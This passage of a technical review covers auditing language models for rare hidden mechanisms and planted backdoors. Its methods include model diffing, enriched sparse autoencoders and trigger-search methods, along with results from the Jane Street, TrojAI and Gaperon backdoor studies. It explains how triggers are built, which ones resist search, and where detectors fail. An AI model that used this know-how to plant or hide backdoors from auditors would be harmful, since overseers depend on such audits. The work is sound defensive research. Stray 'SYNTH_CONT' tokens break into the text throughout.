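$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\lVert (x^{\text{tuned}}-x^{\text{base}}) - \sum_{i \in \text{non-shared}} f_i\,(d_i^{\text{tuned}} - d_i^{\text{base}})\Big\rVert^2$$

which only the non-shared latents can reduce. They also enriched the data with responses that each model wrote to the same general pool of prompts. These made up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens.

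Kassem and colleagues' method found a latent that controlled the trained behaviour in all ten test models, compared with six for the best earlier crosscoder. The test behaviours included believing false facts about baking and giving risky financial advice. When the researchers compared two identical models, every non-shared latent had a relative length between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method produced no false differences. Real comparisons did produce false candidates, since usually only the first of the top three latents examined for each model affected the behaviour. The researchers included the fine-tuning data in training by default, but they report that leaving it out did not materially change the results.

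None of these behaviours depended on a rare trigger. Subtracting one model from the other removes much of the competition from common features, but it does not make the mechanism fire more often. Suppose the difference between two models has a variance of 1 per token, compared with 100 for the activations. Missing the feature in the running example would then leave 10⁻⁸ of the variance unexplained instead of 10⁻¹⁰, which is still far too little to notice. To find a backdoor this way, the auditor also needs data that triggers it. An auditor who knows the trigger can add it to the data, as researchers did for the SAEs in the Gaperon study discussed later.

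#### Finding the domain from the difference

Model diffing can also suggest a domain to an auditor who has none in mind. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) averages the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, over the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts. Translating this average into words, or adding it to the model's activations as it writes, often reveals what the fine-tuning was about. Across 33 test models, an AI agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the fine-tuning as an agent that could only chat with the models.

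Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of these traces. The test models may therefore have been unusually easy to diagnose, and a backdoor taught through a few examples in a large, varied dataset could leave far fewer traces.

Simpler methods may work as well for common differences. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found that using a language model to describe behavioural differences worked about as well as an SAE-based method. Like the other methods, this approach cannot find a triggered difference unless some prompt activates it.

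#### Changed or merely rotated

Even a latent that passes these checks may not represent anything new. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that fine-tuning can rotate the direction of an existing feature, and that dictionary methods cannot yet distinguish this from adding a feature. In its example, a latent for confessing past faults appears only in the fine-tuned model. Its absence from the original model's dictionary does not show that the fine-tuned model uses the latent, or that the original had no representation that could produce the same behaviour.

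### How enrichment can fail

Enrichment does not help if the auditor guesses the wrong domain. If the mechanism in the running example never fires in the target data, making the mix 10% target data lowers the mechanism's rate slightly, to 9 × 10⁻⁹, and using only target data lowers it to zero. An auditor who suspects several domains can divide the target data among them. With ten domains at 1% of the mix each, a mechanism with *q* = 10⁻⁴ in one of them has a rate of 10⁻⁶. The dictionary must then be ten times larger than with a correct single guess, but a hundred times smaller than with typical data.

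Retrieval can fail even when the domain is right, because it selects text that resembles the seed. Muhamed and colleagues warn that an unrepresentative seed may produce an SAE that misses relevant concepts. A file that is ordinary except for an odd trigger string might never rank highly.

A latent can also mean something different outside the domain. In medical text, a latent that fires on "discharge" might seem to represent patients leaving hospital, but in other text it might fire on passages about batteries or military service. False firings also make up a larger share of a latent's firings outside the domain. Suppose a latent fires correctly on one token in 10,000 in the target data and falsely on one token in 100,000 in any data. About 91% of its firings in the target data are correct. In typical data, where the mechanism is active on one token in 100 million, only about 0.1% are correct.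 Before using such a latent as a monitor, or labelling it from domain examples alone, the auditor should run it on a large sample of typical text and read what activates it.

Even within the domain, common structure can crowd out the mechanism. A sample of exam questions contains far more answer options and stock phrases than examples of any particular danger. O'Neill and colleagues put all their questions into one format so that the SAE would need fewer latents for layout. The auditor can also train on a narrower part of the domain. If one hundredth of the domain contains all the mechanism's occurrences, training on that part alone raises *q* a hundredfold, but the auditor has to guess which part it is.

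## Searching for inputs that activate an unknown mechanism

An auditor who has no particular domain to suspect can use the model itself to search for inputs that activate something unusual. If the auditor has a latent with no known activating examples, they can search for inputs that maximise its activity. If they have a reference model, such as an earlier version, they can search for inputs on which the two models differ. An auditor who has only the suspect model can look for strange outputs or for training text that the model has memorised.

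Search is most useful when the trigger may not appear in any text the auditor can collect. A mechanism as common as the running example (*p* = 10⁻⁸) will usually activate at least once in a random sample of 300 million tokens.

### The size of the search space

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000³, or about 10¹⁴, three-token inputs. The table shows the computation needed to try every input of a given length on a model with 8 billion parameters, assuming that inputs with the same opening tokens share the computation for those tokens.

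| Tokens in the input | Possible inputs | Operations to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 10⁴ | 8 × 10¹⁴ |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| 5 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 5 × 10³³ |

Trying every pair of tokens takes about eight times as much compute as running the model on 300 million tokens of text. Trying every triple takes nearly three times as much compute as pretraining the model. A search over sequences longer than two tokens therefore needs some signal that it is getting closer to activating the mechanism.

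### Starting from a latent

Activation maximisation looks for the input that makes a chosen latent, neuron or direction as active as possible. For images, a program can adjust each pixel slightly in whichever direction raises the activity. Tokens are discrete, so a program can only replace one with another. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a common search method, uses gradients to choose the replacements:

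1. Start with a prompt of random tokens and measure the latent's activity *f*.
2. Compute the gradient of *f* with respect to the embedding of each token, the vector that represents it at the model's input. Replacing token *t* at position *j* with token *v* should change the activity by about $(E_v - E_t)\cdot\nabla_j f$, where $E_v$ and $E_t$ are the two embeddings.
3. List the few hundred tokens with the largest predicted gains at each position.
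4. Make many copies of the prompt, each with one token replaced by a token from the list, and run the model on all of them to measure the real gains.
5. Keep the best copy and repeat from step 2.

#### Adding a fluency term

The resulting prompts are usually gibberish, which makes it hard to tell what the latent represents. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, therefore subtract a penalty for improbable text:

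$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i}\left[-\ln P(t_{i+1}\mid t_1,\ldots,t_i)\right]$$

*P* is the probability that a language model assigns to each token given the preceding tokens, and *n* is the length of the prompt. A larger λ gives more natural text but usually less activity. The best value varies between latents, so the method keeps eight prompts at once, each chosen for a different λ. The search often gets stuck, so the method regularly discards all but one of the prompts and restarts from that one.

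One test of the method used a neuron in the model Pythia-12B that responds to phrases such as "for example". The search found that the misspelling "exmaple" also activates it, which would otherwise have required scanning a large dataset. It also found combinations such as "i.e. for example", which activate the neuron more strongly than either phrase alone.

One search run tests about 77,000 prompts of 12 tokens, or 0.9 million tokens. Scanning 300 million tokens takes about as much compute as 300 runs, but a single scan covers every latent, so search takes less compute only for a short list of latents. Each latent may also need several runs. In 60 runs on the "example" neuron, the highest activity found per run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2.

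#### Accidental matches

A thorough search can also find inputs that activate a latent by accident. In the earlier calculation of false firings, random noise along the feature's direction had a standard deviation of about 0.16, compared with a signal of 1. Among 10¹⁴ unrelated inputs, the largest accidental value would be about 1.2, larger than the real feature's signal. A fluency term rules out most of these inputs.

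However, fluency does not guarantee a meaningful result. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) used a search to rewrite one sentence of a story so that a model would call a politician's healthcare plan "rash" instead of "sound". The search produced a near-nonsensical sentence that mentioned fever and headache, which made the medical sense of "rash" more likely. An auditor should therefore check why an input works before treating it as an example of the latent's meaning.

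#### Working backwards from a latent's effects

If a latent never fires on the available text, the tokens it promotes in the output may help find inputs that activate it. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) multiply the latent's direction by the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into token scores. A language model describes the latent based on the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens, and another can use that description to write candidate inputs. On SAEs for Gemma 2, this method found inputs that activated latents previously considered dead. An auditor could use it to check whether a "dead" latent represents something rare.

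The method works best when a latent responds to the same subject that it promotes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that fires on text about business competition and promotes the idea of war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". Guessing its inputs from its outputs alone would give the wrong answer. Similarly, a backdoor that produces gibberish may have a trigger phrase that does not resemble the gibberish.

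### Triggers that need several tokens

Gradient-guided search fails when a detector stays completely off until several tokens are right. Suppose a detector requires three particular tokens in order, and let *m* be the number already in place:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(m - 2)$$

The activity *f* is 0 when *m*, the number of required tokens in place, is 0, 1 or 2, and 1 when *m* is 3. When *m* is 0 or 1, the gradient is zero and no single replacement changes *f*, so the search has no signal that distinguishes good replacements from bad ones.

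A search that tries every single-token change to a prompt can succeed only if the prompt already has at least two of the three required tokens in place. A random prompt has about a 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ chance of this, so the search would need about 830 million starting prompts. Trying all 150,000 replacements for each prompt would take about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ trials, as many as trying every input. If the mechanism's activity rose with each correct token instead, the search could find the tokens one at a time in at most 150,000 trials.

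The trading firm Jane Street built a puzzle around this difficulty. *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes the puzzle, a hand-designed network that outputs 0 for almost every input. The designers made sure solvers could not find the answer by following gradients back from a nonzero output and would have to work out what the network computed.

An auditor can sometimes get a signal to guide the search by maximising a latent's input before ReLU, $w_i \cdot x + b_i$, instead of its activation. If each trigger token adds its own vector to the activations and the latent's encoder sums their contributions, this value rises with every correct token even while the latent is off. This method does not help if an earlier layer has already combined the tokens into a feature that appears only when all of them are present.

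Real detectors may combine tokens more gradually. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model with a planted nine-token Latin trigger. About ten attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, combine the trigger's tokens over four layers, and no head accounts for more than about 3% of the total effect. Partial matches might therefore produce a weak internal signal, although the study did not measure how well a search could follow it.

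#### Inexact triggers

Many planted backdoors also respond to part of their trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to repeat a hostile sentence after a five-token trigger, then tested random subsets of those tokens. In a 270-million-parameter model, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model often responded to three or more tokens, while the Phi-4-mini models were harder to trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that alternative trigger words worked and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

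Search is much easier when part of a trigger is enough to activate a backdoor. If any two of the three tokens in the example were enough, random prompts would succeed about once in 830 million trials, taking about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations instead of 2 × 10²⁴. But *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) describes a backdoor that requires four words in an exact order, because its training data included counterexamples. A later section covers proofs that no efficient search can find certain triggers.

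#### Prompts proposed by language models

When a search gets stuck, a language model can help by changing several tokens at once. Graham and colleagues add this to fluent search in two ways. In one, a language model reads the best prompts so far and writes new ones, which the gradient search then refines. In the other, the program keeps the tokens that contribute most to the latent's activity, and a gap-filling model rewrites the rest.

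Both versions achieved better combinations of activity and fluency than the original method, but Graham and colleagues conclude that it is still difficult to achieve activity and fluency together with current methods. Language-model proposals are most likely to help when the trigger is a recognisable idea, such as a news event from a certain year. A model is unlikely to propose an arbitrary password.

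### Starting from a suspected output

Sometimes the auditor can name a harmful output but not the input that causes it. The auditor can then search for inputs that maximise the probability of that output. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on image classifiers, where the possible outputs are a fixed list of categories.

#### A benchmark with planted triggers

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 backdoors in a network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. Four responded to a small patch pasted into the image, four to a visual style applied to the whole image, and four to an ordinary object in the scene. One of the object backdoors made the network label many images containing a fork as cicadas.

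The researchers tested nine methods of creating images that reveal a trigger, two of them new. Each method received the category that the backdoor produced, but no images containing the trigger. For each method, one hundred people looked at the images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would give 12.5% accuracy. The best single method reached 49%, and none helped people identify the style triggers. People did best when shown the images from all nine methods, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

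One result bears directly on searches that start from latents. Casper and colleagues found the ten internal neurons that most increased the target category's score, then created images to activate each one. This was less effective than creating images to maximise the category's score directly. They suggest that the network usually recognises a trigger using several neurons together, and that many of the ten neurons had little to do with the trigger.

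An audit would usually be harder than this benchmark. The benchmark specified which category to examine and always included the answer among the eight options, and each trigger appeared in roughly one in 1,500 to 3,000 training images.

#### The follow-up competition

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports on a contest that used the same network. One entry beat the 49% record by training an image generator to produce trigger patches. Entrants also tried to identify four secret triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant) without a list of options, knowing only the target categories.

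Two of the five entries identified all four, two identified three, and one identified only the spoon. Both entries that found all four compared the network with a clean one. One measured how sensitive each network was to a long list of named concepts, then looked for concepts that affected only the backdoored network. Nobody found a reliable way to reveal the style triggers.

#### Language models

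Working backwards from an output is harder in language models. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers with a recognisable meaning, such as the year being 2028, knowing only the harmful action. They learned vectors that caused the action when added to the activations, then compared these vectors with SAE latents to see what they represented. The method worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

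### Starting from a reference model

Model diffing uses the difference between two models' activations to find new latents. A search can use the difference to find inputs.

#### Jane Street's language-model contest

In February 2026, Jane Street released a backdoored practice model with 7 billion parameters and three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters. zxsimon's account of the contest, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, describes solving the practice model by looking for the hidden output first.

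The contestant and a teammate compared the practice model's weights with those of the public model it came from, and exaggerated the difference:

$$W_\alpha = W_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{base}})$$

At certain values of α above 1, the modified model wrote out the golden ratio in words when given nearly empty prompts. A second method confirmed this by building text from tokens to which the suspect model assigned much higher probability than the public model did. Gradient-guided search then found inputs that produced the golden ratio, most of which contained "pi". The intended trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but the backdoor often fired on any mention of pi, which must have made the search much easier.

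Many of these inputs worked alone but not when followed by an ordinary question. Searching over several questions at once produced two triggers that also worked on new questions.

The larger models were much harder. The pair found apparent hidden outputs in all three, including endless repetition of "ODE" in the first. As checks, they searched for one model's supposed output in another model, which worked poorly, and for the outputs in the original DeepSeek-V3, which produced no reliable triggers. But the official solution for the first model was entirely different. Given a starting board for the Game of Life, a simulation played on a grid, the model worked out the next board. The checks had shown that "ODE" was specific to the modified model, but not that it was the planted behaviour.

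Another contestant, tushard, relays the official results in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. About 15 people solved the practice model, three fully solved the first large model, and nobody fully solved the other two. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes partial success from examining the weights, after prompting and examining activations had failed.

#### Checking candidates

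False discoveries were common in the contest. When the contestant tushard added "Current year: 2025." to the first large model's system prompt (its general instructions), the model wrote less secure password-checking code. Removing the colon or changing the year to 2026 restored the safer code, but replacing the whole sentence with "Hello." produced the insecure code again. In another case, a promising trigger for the second model worked equally well on the first.

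An auditor should check any candidate input in similar ways, by repeating it, making small changes to it and trying it on a reference model. A result that passes these checks may still be an accident of training. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US government research programme on backdoors, notes that models also develop exploitable shortcuts that nobody planted. Whether a behaviour was planted matters less in an audit than in a contest, because an unplanned behaviour can also be harmful.

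#### Making a reference model

If no earlier version is available, an auditor can train a substitute. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) take a public model they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the substitute learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden one. The auditor then looks for new prompts on which the two models' activations differ most.

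The tests used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect model. The table shows how many standard deviations the average difference was above that for ordinary prompts. The last column shows how well the method ranked the groups related to the hidden behaviour. A perfect score is 1, and the score for random ranking is in brackets.

| Trigger | Trigger prompts | Near-misses | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
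| Intense enthusiasm for Harry Potter | 204 | 3.7 | 0.78 (0.18) |
| Signs of emotional vulnerability | 7.7 | 0.9 | 0.75 (0.28) |
| A policy question from a federal employee | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.62 (0.31) |
| A fixed string | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.40 (0.17) |

The method does not create new prompts, so it depends on the test set containing something close to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues had a language model write the prompts without telling it about any backdoor, but they also asked for a few groups of prompts related to the triggers, because they expected any large collection to include such prompts. That expectation is reasonable for a trigger like Harry Potter, but less so for an arbitrary string. An auditor could search for new, fluent prompts using the difference in activations as the objective.

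### Starting from the suspect model alone

Without a reference, the auditor has to look for signs of a hidden mechanism in the suspect model itself.

#### Text the model has memorised

Bullwinkel and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, avoid most of the search by getting the model to reveal its trigger. Fine-tuned models often memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor, and those examples contain the trigger. The team's scanner has four steps:

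1. **Extract memorised text.** The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
2. **Find repeated fragments.** It groups similar outputs, takes the largest group and joins the short character strings that recur in at least a third of it.
3. **Score candidate triggers.** It divides these fragments into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and places each before a few ordinary questions. A candidate scores well if it makes the model's output more predictable and very different from its normal answer. It also scores well if the tokens of the question pay little attention to it, since backdoored models tended to process the trigger separately from the rest of the prompt.
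4. **Test the best ten.** It flags the model if any of the ten candidates greatly changes its behaviour.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed response and five of six trained to write insecure code. For one of those five insecure-code models, the trigger it found worked but did not resemble the real one. In the five fixed-response models it missed, either the second step failed to isolate the trigger or the third ranked it too low.

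None of the 13 clean models produced a false alarm. With so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence.

The scanner needs only forward passes through the model, but it depends on memorisation. When Haselhorst and colleagues tested this approach on one of their backdoored models, only one of 512 freely generated samples related to the backdoor. A backdoor planted through a few hundred documents in pretraining might also leave less memorised text than one taught by fine-tuning. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner works best for triggers with a fixed response, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

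#### Unusually predictable outputs

An auditor can also search for a fixed hidden output without knowing the trigger. Given the opening words of such an output, a backdoored model predicts the rest with unusual confidence, even without the trigger. BAIT, which won both language-model rounds of the US government programme, can therefore try each token in the vocabulary as a possible opening. This takes about 50,000 starts, regardless of the trigger's length.

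In Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests, BAIT detected 92% of the Phi-4-mini models and 77% of the Llama models, compared with 100% and 83% for their scanner. BAIT often ranked other predictable text above the real hidden output, so it needed a language model to judge which candidates looked suspicious. It also cannot detect a backdoor whose output varies, such as one that writes insecure code or computes the next board in the Game of Life.

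Reese and colleagues write that trigger-reconstruction methods are arguably the most successful in the programme, especially for larger models, but require a lot of computation. They still consider backdoors in large language models an unsolved problem.

#### Large reconstruction error

An auditor could search for inputs that an SAE reconstructs badly, since a mechanism without a latent adds to the reconstruction error. But maximising the raw error would mostly find strange text. The missing feature in the running example barely raises the error on its token, and a string of random symbols could easily raise it more.

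A better objective would be the KL divergence between the model's original outputs and its outputs when the reconstruction is substituted in, combined with a fluency term. The search would still have no gradient to follow if the mechanism stayed completely off until the whole trigger was present.

### From found inputs to a new decomposition

A single confirmed input can solve the problem of rarity for the mechanism that it activates. Suppose a search finds a trigger for the running example. Placing it in 1,000 varied prompts of 100 tokens each gives 1,000 occurrences in 100,000 tokens, whereas typical text would need 10¹¹ tokens to provide as many. These prompts can then serve as target data for an enriched SAE or a targeted parameter decomposition:

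1. Confirm the input with the checks above, and find the shortest version that still works.
2. Place it in many different contexts, so that the decomposition does not learn features of one prompt.
3. Add near-misses that do not cause the behaviour.
4. Train a new decomposition on this data together with typical text.
5. Change or remove the parts that appear responsible, and see whether the behaviour changes.
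6. Search for other inputs that activate those parts, and add any confirmed ones to the data.

Intervening on the parts matters because a part that recognises a trigger may not cause the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that SAE latents distinguished prompts with known triggers from similar prompts almost perfectly, but that those that detected a trigger did not necessarily control the response.

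The first search may find only a fragment of the real trigger, or a different phrase that also activates the mechanism. A latent trained on these examples gives the second search a more specific target, which may lead to the full trigger or to other inputs that activate the same mechanism.

The auditor should also search again after removing the parts from the model. If another input still produces the behaviour, the model has a second mechanism for it, which the first decomposition missed. The auditor can then use that input to start another round.

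## Whether sparse dictionaries recover backdoor triggers

Researchers can test whether a dictionary recovers a rare mechanism by using a model with a known backdoor. They give the model the trigger, see which latents activate, and change those latents to check whether the behaviour changes. The most detailed test of this kind uses Gaperon, a family of English–French language models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining.

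Each of Gaperon's two triggers is three Latin words. When added to an English prompt, one makes the model continue in French and the other in German. The triggers succeed up to 99% of the time. German makes up less than 1% of the models' training text, which affects some of the results below.

### How the triggers work

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* traces the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model with activation patching. This method copies an activation from one run of the model into another and measures how much the output changes. The trigger works in three stages:

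1. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information about the trigger's words at its last token.
2. In layers 8 to 30, the signal stays at that token in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.
3. In the final layer, the MLP, which processes each token separately, turns the signal into higher scores for French words. This step accounts for about 62% of the total effect.

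Replacing the activations at the trigger's last token in any single layer removed nearly all of the effect, so the mechanism has no backup route through other tokens. However, this replacement could also make the model write nonsense.

The signal is hard to recognise in the second stage. The researchers trained simple classifiers to tell French from English activations. The classifiers identified ordinary French text in every layer, but between layers 17 and 26 they classified triggered English prompts as English. The researchers suggest that the signal travels in a direction unrelated to the usual one for French. They caution that the usual direction is poorly defined in these layers, so the patching results are stronger evidence than the comparison of directions.

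The trigger also uses parts of the model that handle ordinary French. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compared the ten attention heads that responded most to each trigger with the ten that contributed most when the preceding text was in French or German. Ten fake Latin triggers of the same length served as a control. In models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, the two lists shared three to six heads, where chance would give almost no overlap.

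Therefore, only the part of the mechanism that recognises the three Latin words is rarely active. The model often writes French, so a dictionary trained on typical text should have latents for writing French, and an auditor could label them correctly without learning that a secret phrase also activates them. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse ordinary mechanisms in the same way.

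### How the Gaperon study scored latents

For *LLM Forensics*, a team that included the researchers behind both circuit studies trained SAEs on the 1- and 8-billion-parameter Gaperon models. Most of the SAEs were trained on 4 billion tokens of normal, enriched or trigger-free data. The normal data followed the models' pretraining mixture. Examples containing a trigger made up about 0.02% of the normal data, about 1% of the enriched data and none of the trigger-free data.

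The researchers then compared each latent's activity on three kinds of text:

- 5,000 English prompts with a trigger added at the end
- 10,000 ordinary requests to translate English into the target language
- about 100 million tokens of pretraining text with the triggers removed

The translation requests help to rule out latents that respond to any switch of language. A good latent fires on the last token of the trigger and nowhere in the other two sets. The researchers scored this with F1, which combines precision (the share of a latent's firings that are correct) and recall (the share of triggers it catches):

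$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The comparison did not include unfamiliar Latin phrases that resemble the triggers, so a latent that responds to unfamiliar Latin words in general could score well. The fake triggers in the study by Lasnier and colleagues would have been a useful fourth set.

A latent with a high F1 counted as a detector, but to count as a causal handle it also had to pass one of two tests on 100 prompts. In the ablation test, setting selected latents to zero had to stop the trigger from switching the language. In the steering test, adding a latent's direction to the activations had to switch the language without the trigger. An ablation result counted only if the trigger still worked at least half the time when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activations. Otherwise, the reconstruction itself could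 have removed the behaviour before any ablation.

### Recovery with normal and enriched data

The table shows the best and median F1 for the main SAE design on the 8-billion-parameter model. Each row covers 12 SAEs, which differed in size (32,768 or 131,072 latents), sparsity setting, and the activations they reconstructed (the residual stream, attention output or MLP output).

| Trigger | Layer | Training data | Best F1 | Median F1 |
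|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 15 | Normal | 0.946 | 0.324 |
| French | 15 | Enriched | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| German | 15 | Normal | 0.946 | 0.700 |
| German | 15 | Enriched | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| French | 26 | Normal | 0.296 | 0.130 |
| French | 26 | Enriched | 0.868 | 0.129 |
| German | 26 | Normal | 0.266 | 0.097 |
| German | 26 | Enriched | 0.743 | 0.106 |

The median matters more for an audit. The researchers could identify the best of 12 SAEs because they knew the trigger, but an auditor who doesn't know it cannot tell which run succeeded. With normal data, half the layer-15 SAEs had no latent that scored above about 0.32 as a French detector. Even if a latent with that score caught every trigger, it would fire falsely about four times for each correct firing.

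Enrichment made recovery at layer 15 close to certain, but at layer 26 it raised the best scores and left the medians almost unchanged. SAE size also mattered in some places. At layer 15, with enriched data, the smaller SAEs on the attention output scored only 0.35 and 0.37 for the French trigger, while the larger ones scored 0.99 and 1.00. A second SAE design gave a similar pattern of F1 scores. The researchers also tried the 24-billion-parameter model, but training did not converge reliably.

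A latent with an excellent F1 can still give mostly false alarms on typical text if the trigger is rare enough. One of the best latents for detecting French had a precision of 0.998, with about ten false firings alongside 5,000 correct ones, or one false firing per 10 million tokens of the comparison text. If the trigger occurred only once per 100 million tokens, as in the running example, the same latent would fire falsely about ten times for every real trigger.

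#### Comparison with the inverse-frequency rule

The figure of 0.02% counts whole examples, whereas the inverse-frequency rule uses the share of tokens. Treating 0.02% as a token frequency would suggest that about 5,000 alive latents are enough. But the SAEs trained on text in stretches of 1,024 tokens. If a triggered example fills one stretch and contains the trigger once, the numbers are very different:

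| Share of examples with a trigger | Occurrences in 4 billion tokens | Frequency per token | Alive latents needed by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | About 780 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 million |
| 1% | About 39,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 |

The true frequencies would be lower if the percentages cover both triggers together, and higher if the examples were shorter.

On these assumptions, the enriched condition is close to the limit of what the larger SAEs should be able to recover, and the normal condition is about 40 times below that limit. The French trigger's low median score fits this, but its best score of 0.946 does not. A latent may have fired on more than one token per trigger, or the trigger may have had an unusually strong effect on the activations. The high score could also come from a latent for something more common that includes the trigger, such as rare Latin words.

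A shortage of examples could also explain the result. Earlier estimates suggested that recovering a feature might take between 1,000 and 27,000 occurrences. The trigger's count falls just below that range in the normal data and above it in the enriched data. Enrichment increased the trigger's frequency and its number of occurrences by the same factor, so the experiment cannot distinguish a shortage of latents from a shortage of examples.

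### Detecting a trigger and controlling it

Near-perfect detectors often had no control over the behaviour. The next table shows the best result at each site in layer 15 with enriched data. "Steering" is the share of untriggered prompts that switched language, and "ablation" is the drop, in percentage points, in the share of triggered prompts that switched.

| Site | Best F1, both triggers | French steering | French ablation | German steering | German ablation |
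|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 1.000 | 2% | 2 | 0% | 1 |
| MLP output | 1.000 | 2% | 2 | 0% | 4 |
| Residual stream | 1.000 | 89% | 79 | 0% | 92 |

The three-stage account of the French trigger explains most of this. By layer 15, the signal is already in the residual stream. Ablating a latent on the attention or MLP output removes only what that component adds in that layer, so the signal still reaches the final layer. Ablating a latent on the residual stream can remove the signal. In the strongest French run, ablation cut the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82% to 3%.

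The German result shows that suppressing a behaviour can be much easier than producing it. Ablation stopped the trigger completely, but none of the latents tested in these SAEs, trained on enriched data, could make the model write German. The researchers attribute this to how little German was in the model's training data. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a latent from an SAE trained on trigger-free data did make the model write German at the same layer. An auditor who relied only on steering would have wrongly dismissed the latents that matter for the German trigger.

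Steering can also give false positives. At layer 15, a latent from an SAE trained on normal data induced French on 95% of untriggered prompts, but ablation on such SAEs reduced the French trigger's success by at most 38 points. A latent for writing French could pass the steering test without being specific to the trigger.

A latent late in the network can be active because earlier layers have already determined the output. In the final layer, the best French latent fired on 95% of triggers, but only 19% of its firings were on triggers, and it mainly promoted common French words. Ablating it together with the two other leading candidates did not reduce the trigger's success. *LLM Forensics* treats these latents as an effect of the language switch rather than its cause.

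The larger model also seems to recognize the triggers in the two languages in partly the same way. In 13 of the 27 layers where the comparison was possible, at least one latent detected both triggers well. The 1-billion-parameter model had no such latents. A latent that responds to several unrelated strange phrases would be worth investigating, since it might help an auditor who knows one trigger find another.

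### Training without the trigger

The trigger-free condition comes closest to a blind audit, in which nobody knows the trigger and it may not appear in the SAE's training text. Some SAEs in this condition still contained latents that responded to the trigger. At layer 15, the best F1 was 0.82 for the French trigger (attention output) and 0.91 for the German trigger (MLP output). Steering one residual-stream latent produced French on 91% of untriggered prompts, and steering another produced German on 93%.

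These latents do not show that the SAEs had recovered the backdoor. In the residual-stream runs with the strongest steering, replacing the original activations with the SAE's reconstruction cut the trigger's success to 16% for French and 0% for German, before the researchers ablated anything. Steering could still make the model write French, but the trigger rarely did. This suggests that the reconstruction kept the more common latents for the languages themselves but lost the signal that connects the Latin words to the change of language, though the study did not measure what the reconstruction left out.

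The missing triggers may not be the only cause. In the enriched condition, four analyses of residual-stream SAEs at one of the two sparsity settings gave similar losses. After reconstruction, the French trigger worked on none of the prompts and the German trigger worked on 11% and 33%, even though these SAEs had latents that detected the triggers with an F1 of 1.000. A dictionary can therefore have a latent that detects a trigger perfectly and still fail to reproduce the trigger's effect.

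At layer 26, by contrast, the best trigger-free detector of the French trigger scored only 0.17, but in some residual-stream runs the triggers still worked after reconstruction, on 75% of prompts for French and 92% for German. Ablating the leading candidates reduced both to 39%. Common latents can apparently together carry a rare signal that none of them identifies alone, as expected from the earlier examples of partial reconstruction.

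Even with the triggers removed from the SAEs' training data, this test was easier than a real blind audit because the researchers used triggered prompts to decide which latents to examine. Without those prompts, an auditor would have to search tens of thousands of latents whose examples look ordinary. Latents that make an English–French model write French would not seem suspicious either.

An auditor with a candidate trigger can check for this loss by adding the SAE's error back to the reconstruction. Adding the error back during ablation would also have let the Gaperon researchers test the runs they had to exclude.

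### A negative result from TrojAI

The US government's TrojAI programme produced one of the few published failures. Reese and colleagues compared two question-answering models based on the language model RoBERTa, one clean and one with a backdoor that made it give the answer "playfully" whenever that word appeared in the text it was reading. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on the MLP outputs of all 12 layers and found many latents with clear meanings, such as quantities or the past.

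They then collected Wikipedia passages containing "playfully", passages containing "talkative" as a false trigger, and passages with neither word. To keep the subject matter comparable, they recorded only the latents active on neutral words such as years and city names. For each pair of passage types they computed the overlap between the two sets of active latents, *A* and *B*:

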